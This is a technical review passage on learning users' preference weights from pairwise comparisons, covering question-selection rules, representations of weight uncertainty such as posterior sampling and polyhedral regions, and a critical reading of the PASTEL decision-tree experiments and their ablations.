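Information gain and variance agree on that order, but they can differ when predictions are confident. Suppose two weight vectors give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 for one question and 0.99 and 0.89 for another. The variance is the same for both questions, but the information gain is about 0.007 bits for the first and 0.037 bits for the second. The unlikely answer to the second question would be strong evidence for the vector under which its probability is 0.11 rather than 0.01. The second question is also easier to answer, since a user with either set of weights has a clear preference.

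Bıyık and colleagues introduced the rule to replace volume removal, then a popular way to choose questions. Volume removal picks the question whose answer is expected to eliminate the most probability from the possible weights, before rescaling what remains. For two options, this means maximizing the average of 1 − p² − (1 − p)² over those weights. The expression reaches its maximum of one half when p = 0.5. Two identical options give p = 0.5 for every possible user, so they get the highest possible score even though the answer provides no information. Volume removal had worked in practice only because its search for the best question usually got stuck before finding that solution.

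Even when volume removal avoided identical options, it tended to produce questions that were hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, at anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which splits the range in half, but the user can't tell the two speeds apart. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), each participant answered 15 questions chosen by volume removal and 15 chosen by information gain. The system learned significantly faster with information gain, and simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

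Because the score is in bits, the system can also use it to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a threshold, based on factors such as the time it takes, and stop when no question's information gain exceeds its threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 bits, the system would ask the power-or-durability question but not the version with a smaller gap. If PASTEL used this rule with its present update, it could stop much too early, because every question has zero information gain when the candidates are identical.

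Information gain also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model accurately describes how the user answers. If it doesn't, the system can choose the wrong questions.

### Learning the weights or making the decision

The answer to a question can reveal a lot about the weights without affecting which policy the user should get. Suppose only A, B, C and D are available and w is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0.375 and 0.667. With error-free answers, comparing A with B yields 0.99 bits, and comparing B with C yields 0.69. Both information gain and the range rule therefore choose A and B.

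But asking about A and B doesn't raise the expected utility of the recommendation, because the system should recommend C whichever of the two the operator prefers. If the operator prefers B, w averages 0.44, and C's expected utility is 5.75 against 5.63 for B. If the operator prefers A, C leads by more. Asking about B and C can change the recommendation. There is an 18% chance that the operator prefers B to C, and B is then better by 0.375 on average, so asking raises the expected utility of the recommendation by about 0.07.

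The knowledge gradient measures this expected improvement. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to choose pairs for people balancing a model's accuracy against the privacy of its training data. A related approach still uses information gain, but measures it for the quantity that matters to the decision. In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026), clinicians compare possible patient outcomes, and the system picks the question that should reveal the most about the treatment effect in the population it will make decisions for.

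The knowledge gradient is based on only the next answer, so if two answers might change a recommendation together but neither could alone, it is zero for both questions. Another reason to learn about the weights in general is that PASTEL's evolutionary search will use them to build policies that don't exist yet.

### Creating options worth comparing: CRED

Even a good selection rule can only choose among the options it has. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) creates options specifically for its questions. Before each question, it samples weight vectors from the posterior distribution to represent its uncertainty, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and finds the best behaviour for each, either by training a policy or by planning a trajectory directly. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of the resulting trajectories and shows the user the pair with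 the highest gain. As with PASTEL's separate searches, optimizing for different weights produces options that help to tell possible users apart.

CRED also changes the environment in which the user sees the behaviour. If a delivery robot's shortest route is paved, no comparison on that map will reveal how the user feels about grass. CRED can simulate the same streets with other surfaces and search for the version in which the best question is most informative. A turbine system could similarly show two policies in a simulated storm, where their effects on wear differ most.

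Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on a lunar lander, a robot arm carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and a delivery robot. The correlation between the true and learned rewards reached 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 respectively, and passed 0.95 within 4 questions for the lander and 10 for the arm. A baseline that built its trajectories from the average of the posterior levelled off at around 0.6 and produced no informative questions after about the eighth. It is similar to using a point estimate, since it generates behaviour for one weight vector and adds random variation.

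Part of that gap came from the environments, because the baseline always used the same one. To separate the two effects, Tung and colleagues tested CRED without environment design, and then without separate trajectories for different weight vectors. In all three domains, each change made CRED either learn more slowly or end up less accurate. Choosing environments at random was also worse than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments did about as well as CRED.

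Tung and colleagues then ran a study with 25 people, who answered six questions per task under each of three methods. The table gives the median results. Participants rated ease from 1 to 7, and a lower workload is better.

| Method | Correlation, tabletop | Correlation, delivery | Ease of choosing | Mental workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
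| Trajectories from the average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantage in accuracy was statistically significant except against random trajectories in the tabletop task. Tung and colleagues told the participants which preferences to express, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study tested how well CRED recovered assigned preferences. People may be less sure of their own preferences than of assigned ones.

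The study doesn't compare rules for choosing questions either, because the method with random trajectories also selects by information gain. Its results support generating the options from several different weight vectors. They also show a limit of simulated users, which receive the exact feature values however confusing the behaviour looks. Random trajectories were competitive with CRED in the simulated delivery task, but real people found them harder to compare, partly because the robot didn't always head for its goal.

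CRED's drawback is the computation it requires, since it needs a new set of trajectories for every environment it considers. Each of PASTEL's trees comes from a search that takes about a minute, so trying dozens of environments before every question would keep the user waiting far too long.

### Questions that people can answer

Choosing questions by information gain avoids those on which the user is indifferent, but it doesn't account for how hard a comparison is. Even when two policies differ clearly in utility, the user may have to weigh six features at once to compare them. In EARS, users therefore only compare outcomes that differ in at most two features. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this limit in advance because they expected it to make answers more reliable, but they didn't test it.

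Showing only pairs that differ in two features needn't prevent the system from learning all the weights. With four features, a user who answers questions about reward and depth, depth and leaves, and leaves and the flag gives information on every relative weight, as long as each feature matters to the user. But a change to a decision tree often alters its reward, depth and number of leaves together, so PASTEL, which compares real policies, may have few such pairs. EARS invents the outcomes it compares, so it can always construct such a pair, though one that may include an outcome that could never happen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about such outcomes.

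Another way to simplify a question is to tell the user what to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has watched a person demonstrate a task. The person may have carefully kept a coffee mug away from a laptop but paid little attention to how close it came to other people. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it inferred about distance to people, and assumes that features irrelevant to the task have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about distance to people because that is the feature it is uncertain about. It also tells the user about this uncertainty and asks them to focus on that feature.

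In simulations, correcting the robot's starting beliefs in this way improved results by up to 30.8% over standard active learning, and the gains were largest when there were few questions. In a study with real users, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together. Merker and colleagues assume that users who receive an explanation ignore all the other features. If a user still chooses a trajectory because it stays away from the laptop, the robot will wrongly treat that choice as evidence about distance to people. EARS avoids this problem by restricting the options so that the other features are equal.

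Researchers also disagree about whether pairwise comparisons are the right kind of question. Quadt and colleagues prefer them because they are much easier than rating each option with a number. Yang and colleagues think they demand a lot of effort for little information, and instead ask the user to pick the best point on a hypothetical curve of privacy against accuracy. One such choice can convey more than one bit, and in their experiments the system needed fewer interactions than the alternatives. A curve works because there are only two objectives. With PASTEL's four features, the user would have to search a three-dimensional surface of trade-offs, which no simple plot can show.

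## Other ways to represent uncertainty about the weights

PASTEL runs its searches and chooses its questions using three plausible weight vectors, all of which move after every answer. A system can instead draw new vectors from the posterior distribution each time, keep the whole region of weights that fit the answers, or fix its vectors in advance and change only their probabilities. A wrong answer affects these methods very differently.

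### Samples from the posterior

*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) starts with a uniform distribution over the weights. After each comparison, it multiplies every weight vector's probability by the probability that a user with those weights would have given the answer the user gave. The system stores the questions, the answers and a set of sampled weight vectors that it replaces after each answer.

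Suppose the turbine's operator has preferred C to D and C to A, and now prefers G to E. β is 3, and before the operator gave any answers, every value of w (the weight on power) between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The table shows the calculation for four values of w.

| w | Probability of the first two answers | Probability of choosing G over E | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
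| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

To turn these products into probabilities, the system would have to divide them by a total over all possible weights, which is hard to compute when there are many objectives. A Markov chain avoids this because it uses only the ratio of two products. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) runs the chain as follows:

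1. Start at the estimate from the previous round, say w = 0.5.
2. Draw a proposal uniformly from all possible weights, say w = 0.4.
3. Divide the proposal's product by the current point's. Here the ratio is 0.56/0.39, or 1.43. If it is at least 1, move to the proposal.
4. If the ratio is below 1, move with a probability equal to the ratio. From w = 0.4, the chain would accept a proposal of 0.3 about half the time and a proposal of 0.6 about 3% of the time.
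5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Discard the early points, which depend on where the chain started, and then keep only one point in every L, because neighbouring points are similar.

The remaining points are approximate draws from the posterior. In this example, the operator's third answer moves the posterior mean of w from 0.50 to 0.38 and reduces the standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.10. If the operator had chosen E, the mean would have risen to 0.61 and the standard deviation would have fallen to 0.09. The remaining uncertainty therefore depends on the operator's answer, whereas under PASTEL's formula the answer cancels out of the spread.

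Each step of the chain takes little computation with four weights and 40 answers, but the chain can need many steps. If the plausible weights cover a tenth of the original range in each of three directions, only about one uniform proposal in 1,000 falls within the plausible region. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses the adaptive Metropolis algorithm, which proposes nearby points and learns suitable step sizes from the chain's history. The paper still describes choosing questions one at a time as slow, because each question needs a new run of the sampler and a new search for the best pair. The samples also depend on the noise model. If the system assumes too large a β, it treats careless answers as strong evidence.

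Sampling is much harder when the reward model is a neural network rather than a few weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* instead approximates the posterior by a normal distribution over a few directions in the network's parameters. An extended Kalman filter updates this distribution using only the newest answer, whereas an ensemble of networks must retrain every member on all the data. In simulated control tasks, the filter learned at least as much per question as four other Bayesian methods and ran much faster.

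For a linear utility with four weights, such a filter would store only 14 numbers: four means and ten variances and covariances. However, it replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, which can be a poor approximation when the two policies are far apart. In the turbine example, with a noise variance of 0.25, the filter would put w at 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05 after the operator chose G, whereas the exact posterior has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The filter would reduce the standard deviation by the same amount if the operator chose E, a weakness it shares with PASTEL's update.

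A system that has a posterior over the weights may still use only the posterior's mean to build a policy. Shen and colleagues inferred 29 reward weights for each of two simulated personas, using 500 answers per persona, and trained a summarization policy on each persona's mean weights. For one persona, Ward, the judge preferred this policy to one trained on equal weights in 98% of the comparisons that had a winner. The mean may be a good enough summary after 500 answers, but PASTEL asks far fewer questions, so a mean would leave out much more uncertainty.

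### The region of consistent weights

If answers contain no errors, the system can do without probabilities and store the region itself, as one inequality per answer. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, write the update as an intersection, which in this notation is

new region = old region ∩ {θ : (f_chosen − f_rejected) · θ ≥ 0}

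When the operator chooses G over E, for example, the upper limit on w falls from 0.667 to 0.5.

With more objectives, the region is a many-sided solid, and successive cuts can be nearly parallel, leaving it long and thin. Marketing researchers have used this approach since the early 2000s, but according to Wei and colleagues, nobody had proved that the classical version always shrinks the region to a single point. Their version makes sets of cuts at right angles to each other, through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region. They prove that each set reduces the region's diameter by at least a fixed proportion, as long as every answer is correct.

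### Cutting and sieving

Zilberstein and colleagues combine two ways of narrowing the region. For up to 30 questions, their algorithm cuts the region through its analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of the distances to all the boundary planes. After the operator's first two answers, the centre would be at about w = 0.52. The algorithm generates two hypothetical outcome profiles that have equal utility at the analytic centre and differ in the direction where the weights seem most uncertain. Each answer removes a large part of the region.

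This phase works quickly at first but can stall when the system needs a precise answer. There is no advance limit on the number of questions. The error bound comes from the size of the final region, so it is available only after the questions end.

The algorithm then switches to sieving. It builds a large set of profiles of length 1, spaced closely enough that one lies near every possible direction, and looks for the user's favourite. That also reveals the weights, because a user whose weight vector has length 1 gets the most utility from the profile identical to it. For example, a user with weights (0.6, 0.8) gets a utility of 1 from (0.6, 0.8), 0.96 from (0.8, 0.6) and 0.6 from (1, 0). Each round of sieving has three steps:

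1. Draw a random sample of the remaining profiles and add the current favourite.
2. Ask the user enough comparisons to sort the sample, and make the top profile the new favourite.
3. Remove every profile that the answers so far show cannot beat the favourite.

When only a few profiles remain, the user's answers settle which of them is best.

The system can remove a profile x without asking the user to compare it directly if the largest value of (x − y) · θ over all the remaining weights θ is zero or less, where y is the current favourite. Suppose the turbine also had a policy with features (9, 1.5). None of A, B, C and D dominates it, so a Pareto filter would keep it. But it beats C only when w is above 0.714, and the operator's first two answers have already limited w to at most 0.667, so the system can drop it. B has to stay because it beats C when w is below 0.43.

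Finding that largest value requires solving a linear program. With six objectives and a target error of 0.05, the set contains millions of profiles, and Zilberstein and colleagues could check them all in seconds.

### How many questions this takes

Let d be the number of objectives and ε the largest acceptable distance between the estimated and true weight vectors, both of length 1. If answers are correct, the expected number of questions for the combined algorithm is at most of order

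d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))

plus the questions from the cutting phase. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than order d log(1/ε). Each answer has three possible values (the first option, the second, or too close to call), so Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different records. The system needs a separate record for each of roughly (1/ε)^(d−1) distinguishable weight vectors. With six objectives and ε = 0.05, that is 3.2 million vectors, which require at least 14 questions if one ignores the constants.

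Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) come close to this limit in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* with a binary search along one axis of the weight space at a time. Their method, which Zilberstein and colleagues call attribute-wise binary search, needs on the order of d log(d/ε) questions. Ge and colleagues also prove that a system may be unable to learn the weights at all if it can't choose its questions. This happens, for example, if one option in every pair dominates the other.

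Zilberstein and colleagues also tested minimax regret. This method finds the option whose largest possible loss of utility across all the remaining weights is smallest, and selects questions whose answers should reduce that loss. A small loss within one set of policies doesn't guarantee a small loss within another, which would be a drawback for a system like PASTEL that keeps building new policies. For the comparison, the researchers therefore measured regret over all profiles of length 1, where a small value does mean that the weights are accurate.

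The experiments tested each method on the same 20 random weight vectors, with six objectives and a limit of 250 questions. With error-free answers, random questions never reached the target accuracy. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for the stricter targets, and cutting alone needed up to about 50. The combined algorithm needed fewer questions than sieving alone, cutting alone or minimax regret, and about as many as attribute-wise binary search.

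To simulate users' mistakes, the experiment added a random number between −δ and δ to the difference in utility before each answer. Attribute-wise binary search deteriorated the most, and the combined algorithm's error was 30% lower. But the combined algorithm's error also grew, to somewhat under 0.35 at δ = 0.1. An error of 0.35 is seven times the target of 0.05 and corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between the true and estimated weights.

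### What one wrong answer can do

Suppose the operator's true weight on power, w, is 0.45, and the system knows that w lies between 0.375 and 0.667. The system asks the operator to choose between E and G. The operator should prefer G, but with β = 3 there is a 12% chance of choosing E by mistake. If that happens, the region becomes 0.5 to 0.667, which excludes the true value.

Later answers won't expose the mistake. Every further question tests whether w is above some value between 0.5 and 0.667, and the operator correctly indicates each time that it is lower. The answers are all consistent with each other and the region shrinks toward 0.5, so the system reports a wrong value with high precision. A posterior would behave better, because one mistaken answer makes w = 0.45 less likely without ruling it out.

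The remedy is to leave a margin, δ. If the operator chooses E, the system concludes only that E's utility is at most δ below G's. With δ = 1, that means w is at least 0.423, so the true value is still possible. But the margin also makes the correct answers less informative. The first two would have limited w to between 0.125 and 0.833, instead of between 0.375 and 0.667.

No margin is completely safe under the Bradley-Terry model, because it allows errors of any size. Sieving adds another risk because it removes profiles by combining several answers, and the errors in those answers add up. Zilberstein and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers in each combination at 4, so with their margin of 0.01, answer errors can add at most 0.04 to the utility lost by removing a profile. The cap may leave more profiles in place after each round, so their limit on the number of questions is no longer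 guaranteed.

Ge and colleagues handle noise by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The number of repeats needed is proportional to 1/(p − ½)², where p is the probability of a correct answer when the difference in utility is barely large enough to matter. With six objectives, a target error of 0.05 and β = 10, p is about 0.56, and each question needs several thousand repeats by their formula. People who recognize a repeated question may also repeat a wrong answer.

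### Fixed candidates with changing probabilities

A system can keep its candidates fixed and change how much weight it gives each one. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, do this with reward models, which are neural networks that predict which of two texts people will prefer. Their method, HyRe, trains a network with many output heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Adding 100 heads to a model with 2 billion parameters increases the parameter count by only 0.03%. All the heads learn from the same data, but fixed random functions like those of Osband and colleagues keep them different.

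The user then labels a few examples, and HyRe gives head k the probability

p_k = exp(−L_k) / (exp(−L₁) + … + exp(−L_K))

where L_k is the number of examples that head k gets wrong and K is the number of heads. Each mistake therefore divides a head's share by e, or about 2.7, relative to the others. If three heads make zero, one and three mistakes, their probabilities are 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. HyRe's final prediction is the average of the heads' predictions, weighted by these probabilities.

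Bayes' rule would scale each head's share by the probability that the head gave to the user's choice, which makes the result sensitive to a single odd label. A head that gave that choice a probability of 0.001 would lose nearly all its influence, whereas HyRe only divides its share by 2.7. On a set of prompts that a model should decline to answer, ten examples raised accuracy from 59% to 71% when HyRe counted mistakes, but only to 62% when it used probabilities.

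The next table gives HyRe's percent accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. HyRe received the stated number of examples for each dataset in the test. The last column gives the accuracy of the best possible weighting of the heads, found using the test answers.

| Model size | Original model | Heads weighted equally | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Best possible weighting |
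|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

These gains are modest. The smaller model got slightly worse with one example and needed five to match the original. Lee and colleagues report larger gains elsewhere, where accuracy improved by 20% across 32 personalization tasks. They found that most of the benefit from adding heads came between 5 and 25 heads, which suggests that three fixed candidates would be too few.

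HyRe can't find a preference that its heads don't cover. On a test of harmlessness, reweighting raised the ensemble's accuracy from 51% to 58%, while retraining the model on that kind of data reached 73%. Reweighting also brought no improvement on four datasets where the new data differed for reasons other than people's preferences.

Independent tests of HyRe seem to be scarce, but later methods use similar updates. *MiCRo* (2025) also keeps a fixed set of reward heads and reweights them with Hedge, an older algorithm that shifts weight towards the predictors that have done best. It uses context, such as the user's instructions, to decide which heads apply. *HyperTrace* (2026) describes its candidates in words, for example that the user wants concise implementation details, and a language model scores how well each description predicts the user's choices. When several descriptions become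 redundant, HyperTrace merges them and uses the freed slots for preferences that the set doesn't yet cover. This addresses the main weakness of fixed candidates, provided the language model generates the right descriptions.

With a linear utility and few objectives, a system can cover the whole space of weights with a grid. If no weight is negative, a total weight of 1 can be divided among four features in steps of 0.1 in 286 ways. The system could keep all 286 vectors and multiply each one's probability by the Bradley-Terry probability of every answer, without a Markov chain. With ten features, the same grid would have 92,378 vectors.

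A fixed set of candidate vectors would also suit PASTEL because its searches are slow. It could run one search for each of 25 well-spaced vectors before the first question, but it could no longer build trees for weights between those vectors.

### A point estimate with an error bound

A point estimate can also come with a guarantee. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the user answers correctly when the utilities of two policies differ by more than ε, which describes the user's own precision, and otherwise reports that the policies are indistinguishable. The method starts with the best policy for each single objective, asks the user to compare these policies, and uses the winner as a benchmark. It then measures the utility of other policies as a multiple of the benchmark's.

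To do this, it mixes the benchmark with a "do nothing" policy that scores zero on every objective. Suppose the turbine's operator has weights (0.4, 0.6), so that B, the benchmark, has a utility of 6 and A has a utility of 4. The system asks whether the operator prefers A or a mixture that uses B half the time and does nothing otherwise. The mixture has a utility of 3, so the operator chooses A. A binary search then tries shares of B of 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875. If ε is 0.2, the operator can't distinguish A from the last mixture, which has a utility of 4.125. The system therefore estimates that power matters about 0.6875 times as much as durability, which gives weights of (0.41, 0.59).

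With k objectives, the system repeats this for enough policies to solve for all the weights, which takes on the order of k log(k/ε) questions. Shao and colleagues prove that, if the system sets one parameter correctly, the resulting policy's utility falls short of the best policy's by at most on the order of k^(13/6) ε^(1/3). Because of the cube root, the user must be able to detect differences an eighth as large to halve this bound.

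The method also needs a real policy that scores zero on everything. A stopped turbine wouldn't qualify, because it produces no power but wears very little. The bound limits how much the user can lose, but it doesn't identify which other weights are plausible.

The table compares these representations with PASTEL's. It leaves out the cost of building policies.

| Representation | Effect of a wrong answer | Computation after an answer | Guarantee | What a user can inspect |
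|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few moving candidates | Shifts all of them, though later answers can move them back | One short formula per candidate | None for the spread | A few weight vectors and their votes |
| Posterior samples | Makes the true weights less likely | A new run of the Markov chain | Correct in the long run if the prior and noise model are right | A range for each weight and each policy's chance of being best |
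| Consistent region | Can exclude the true weights for good unless there is a margin | Linear programs | A limit on the error if all mistakes stay within the margin | Limits on each weight and the policies that can still win |
| Fixed candidates | Reduces the share of the candidates that disagree with it | One multiplication per candidate | Settles on the best stored candidates, which may not be close to the user's weights | The probability of each candidate |
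| Point estimate with a bound | Can send the binary search the wrong way | One step of a binary search | A limit on lost utility if the user errs only on close comparisons | One weight vector and one bound |

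## What the experiments show about keeping several candidates

PASTEL found decision trees that suited its simulated users much better than those from two simpler methods. But Milani and colleagues report results only for an ensemble of three candidates, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the ensemble rather than the rest of the algorithm. Their ablations, which remove or replace one part of PASTEL at a time, narrow this down, and experiments on related systems provide some indirect evidence.

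### The simulated users and the score

In both tasks, CartPole and PotholeWorld, a decision tree can represent the policy with the highest reward. Each simulated user has a weight for each of the four features (reward, depth, number of leaves and the flag) and answers according to the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10. The absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Dividing that total among the four features in steps of 0.25 gives the 35 preference vectors used for each task. Four of these vectors put weight on a single feature, 18 on two, 12 on three, and one on all four.

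Milani and colleagues ran every vector with three random seeds, which makes 105 runs per task. PASTEL asked 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld. They then scored the recommended tree by its utility u under the user's true weights:

score = (u − u_worst) / (u_best − u_worst)

The evolutionary search found u_best using the true weights and u_worst using the same weights with all their signs reversed. A score of 1 therefore means PASTEL did as well as a search that was given the user's weights from the start. There might still be a better tree that the search can't find.

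High scores are also easier to get than they seem, because the worst tree can be very bad. Suppose a user cares only about having few leaves, and the two searches find trees at the ends of the range, with 1 and 1,024 leaves. A tree with 52 leaves would then score 0.95, although the user would probably find it far too long to check.

### PASTEL against VIPER and RDPS

The first baseline, VIPER, returns the tree with the highest reward without querying the user. It does well for users who care mostly about reward, but it does well for others only by chance.

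The second is Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS). It shows the user the current favourite and a randomly chosen tree, and whichever the user prefers becomes the new favourite. It never estimates the user's weights, so an answer about one pair provides no information about any other tree. If a user made no errors, the favourite after 20 questions would be the best of 21 randomly drawn trees, and on average about one tree in 22 would still be better.

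PASTEL scored substantially higher than both baselines in both tasks, averaging 0.987 in CartPole and 0.977 in PotholeWorld. It also improved faster than RDPS as the number of questions grew. In PotholeWorld, RDPS happened to start with good trees but then made little progress. A run of 20 questions took around five minutes with PASTEL, compared with one minute with RDPS. These times don't include the time a real user would spend thinking, because simulated users answer instantly.

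These comparisons show that PASTEL as a whole works on these tasks. But it differs from RDPS in several ways, since it estimates weights, builds new trees, filters out dominated trees, chooses its questions and keeps three candidates. A version with a single candidate might have beaten RDPS too.

### The noise test

Milani and colleagues repeated the CartPole comparison at three noise levels, which they call easy (β = 10), medium (β = 30) and hard (β = 50). PASTEL scored higher than both baselines at every level, and its results varied less than RDPS's.

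The labels contradict the paper's formula for the user's answers. In that formula, a larger β makes answers more reliable, so the "hard" users would make the fewest mistakes. If one tree's utility is 0.1 higher than another's, the user picks the better tree with probability 0.73 when β = 10, 0.95 when β = 30 and 0.99 when β = 50.

The experiments may have divided the utility difference by β instead of multiplying by it. A user who cares only about leaves and compares two trees that differ by 100 leaves would then answer correctly with probability above 0.999 when β = 10, 0.97 when β = 30 and 0.88 when β = 50, which fits the labels. The users in the main experiment, with β = 10, would hardly ever have made a mistake. If the experiments instead followed the formula, the main experiment was already the noisiest of the three, and the extra tests only made the task easier. PASTEL beat RDPS either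 way, but how much noise it can tolerate remains unclear.

### How close the candidates came to the true weights

After each question, Milani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each of the three candidates and the user's true weights. They ranked the candidates from least to most similar and averaged the similarity at each rank over all runs. All three averages rose quickly over the first few questions and then levelled off.

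Milani and colleagues expected this plateau. Once the candidates point in roughly the right direction, they already rank the available trees well, and further questions do little to separate the remaining candidates. PASTEL's constant learning rate could also produce a plateau, because it keeps the candidates fluctuating around the best weights no matter how many answers it receives. Lowering the learning rate late in a run would help distinguish the two explanations, since it should raise the plateau only if the fluctuations contribute to it.

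We can't tell from the curves whether the candidates' spread is a good guide to their error. Suppose the turbine operator's true weights are (0.5, 0.5). The candidates (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) each have a similarity of 0.98 to the truth, and so would two identical copies of (0.6, 0.4). Only the first pair represents any uncertainty about the operator's preferences, but both pairs would produce the same curve. To test the spread, we would need to check whether the candidates were further from the truth in runs where they disagreed more.

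### Removing one part at a time

The table gives the average score, with its standard error, for PASTEL and four reduced versions.

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Complete PASTEL | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| No new trees after the initial population | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
| All questions first, then the search | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
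| Random questions | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |

Without the evolutionary search, PASTEL can only recommend a tree from its initial population. Its result in CartPole was 0.1 worse, which would be equivalent to about 100 extra leaves for a user who cares only about the number of leaves. The initial trees all imitate an expert trained for reward, so it makes sense that they suit many users with other priorities less well.

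Asking all the questions before searching made no difference in CartPole but made results much worse in PotholeWorld. Milani and colleagues explain that PotholeWorld's initial population contains few trees from the best regions. PASTEL therefore asked all 40 questions about mediocre trees, and the weights it learned guided the search badly. In CartPole, the initial trees were varied enough to learn the weights from.

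In PotholeWorld, the version that searched after the last question (0.716) also did much worse than the version that never searched (0.935). Both learned the user's weights from the same initial population, so the weights were good enough to pick a decent tree from that population but not to guide a search beyond it. Suppose the comparisons leave the penalty on leaves slightly too small. If the initial trees have between 5 and 20 leaves, this error hardly affects their ranking. But a search that maximizes the estimated utility can keep adding leaves in exchange for small gains elsewhere, and the error grows with every leaf. When PASTEL alternates between questions and searches, it can show such a tree to the user, who rejects it, and the next update corrects the weights. The large standard error suggests that the search did very badly for some users and well for others.

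An ensemble could in principle provide a warning here, because candidates with different weights on leaves will score a tree with hundreds of leaves differently, but PASTEL's three candidates did not prevent the failure.

The Pareto filter made a small difference. It improved the result in CartPole by 0.023, which is nearly three times the standard error of the difference (treating the runs as independent). The improvement of 0.010 in PotholeWorld could be chance.

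Random questions did about as well as those chosen by PASTEL's cosine rule. The differences in both tasks are within the margin of error, and in CartPole random questions scored 0.001 higher, although Milani and colleagues describe a minor drop in both tasks. They find the result encouraging because PASTEL could start with random questions and switch to targeted ones later. But these experiments give no evidence that the cosine rule helps. Any advantage might be visible only early on, after five or ten questions, before the scores get close to 1.

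*LEMUR* (2026), which also covers learning from preferences with several objectives, reports a similar result. Choosing the most uncertain pairs of behaviour clips from a pool ten times larger than needed was only modestly better than choosing pairs at random. The amount of behaviour each question covered mattered much more.

### The missing comparison

None of the ablations changes the number of candidates, so the contribution of the ensemble itself is unknown. Running PASTEL with N = 1 would be an obvious start. But PASTEL runs one search per candidate, so this would also cut the number of searches by two thirds, and a worse result might only reflect less searching. A fair experiment needs at least four versions, with the same users, seeds and initial trees:

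1. One candidate and one search per round.
2. One candidate and three searches per round, each with a different random seed.
3. Three candidates and three searches per round, as in PASTEL.
4. Three candidates that choose the questions and vote at the end, with three searches per round that all use the candidates' average.

Comparing versions 2 and 3 shows the benefit of the ensemble when the amount of search is the same. If version 4 did as well as version 3, that benefit would come from the questions or the final vote. If version 4 did only as well as version 2, the benefit would come from the more varied trees that separate candidates produce.

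Scores should be recorded early in each run, because three candidates that have nearly converged behave much like one. Larger ensembles could also improve on PASTEL's final scores only slightly, by at most 0.023 in PotholeWorld and 0.013 in CartPole. A difference would be easier to detect with fewer questions or more features. If scores varied as much as PASTEL's did in PotholeWorld, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 would require about two and a half times as many runs per version. Comparing the versions user by user would reduce that number.

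The closest existing evidence for short weight vectors comes from Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning*. Their system keeps 25 weight vectors and learns from pairwise comparisons with the same logistic formula as PASTEL. It gives each possible solution a score,

(1 − γ) × average utility + γ × spread of the utilities

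where γ = 1/t for question t, and shows the user two high-scoring solutions. The spread therefore dominates at first, but by the tenth question it counts for only a tenth of the score.

In one test, 20 simulated users chose the components of a computer. The next table compares using only the average, only the spread, and both. Regret is the share of the best possible utility that is lost with the final recommendation, and a user counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between the recommendation and the best solution.

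| Questions chosen by | Regret | Questions needed to get regret below 10% | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread only | 8.0% | 78 | 45% |
| Average only | 2.7% | 55 | 60% |
| Both | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |

Choosing by average utility amounts to using a point estimate, although averaging 25 trained vectors may give a better estimate than training one. Adding the spread helped a little, but the difference in regret was less than twice its standard error, and only four more users were satisfied (16 against 12). Using the spread alone was much worse, probably because it often led to questions about solutions no user would want.

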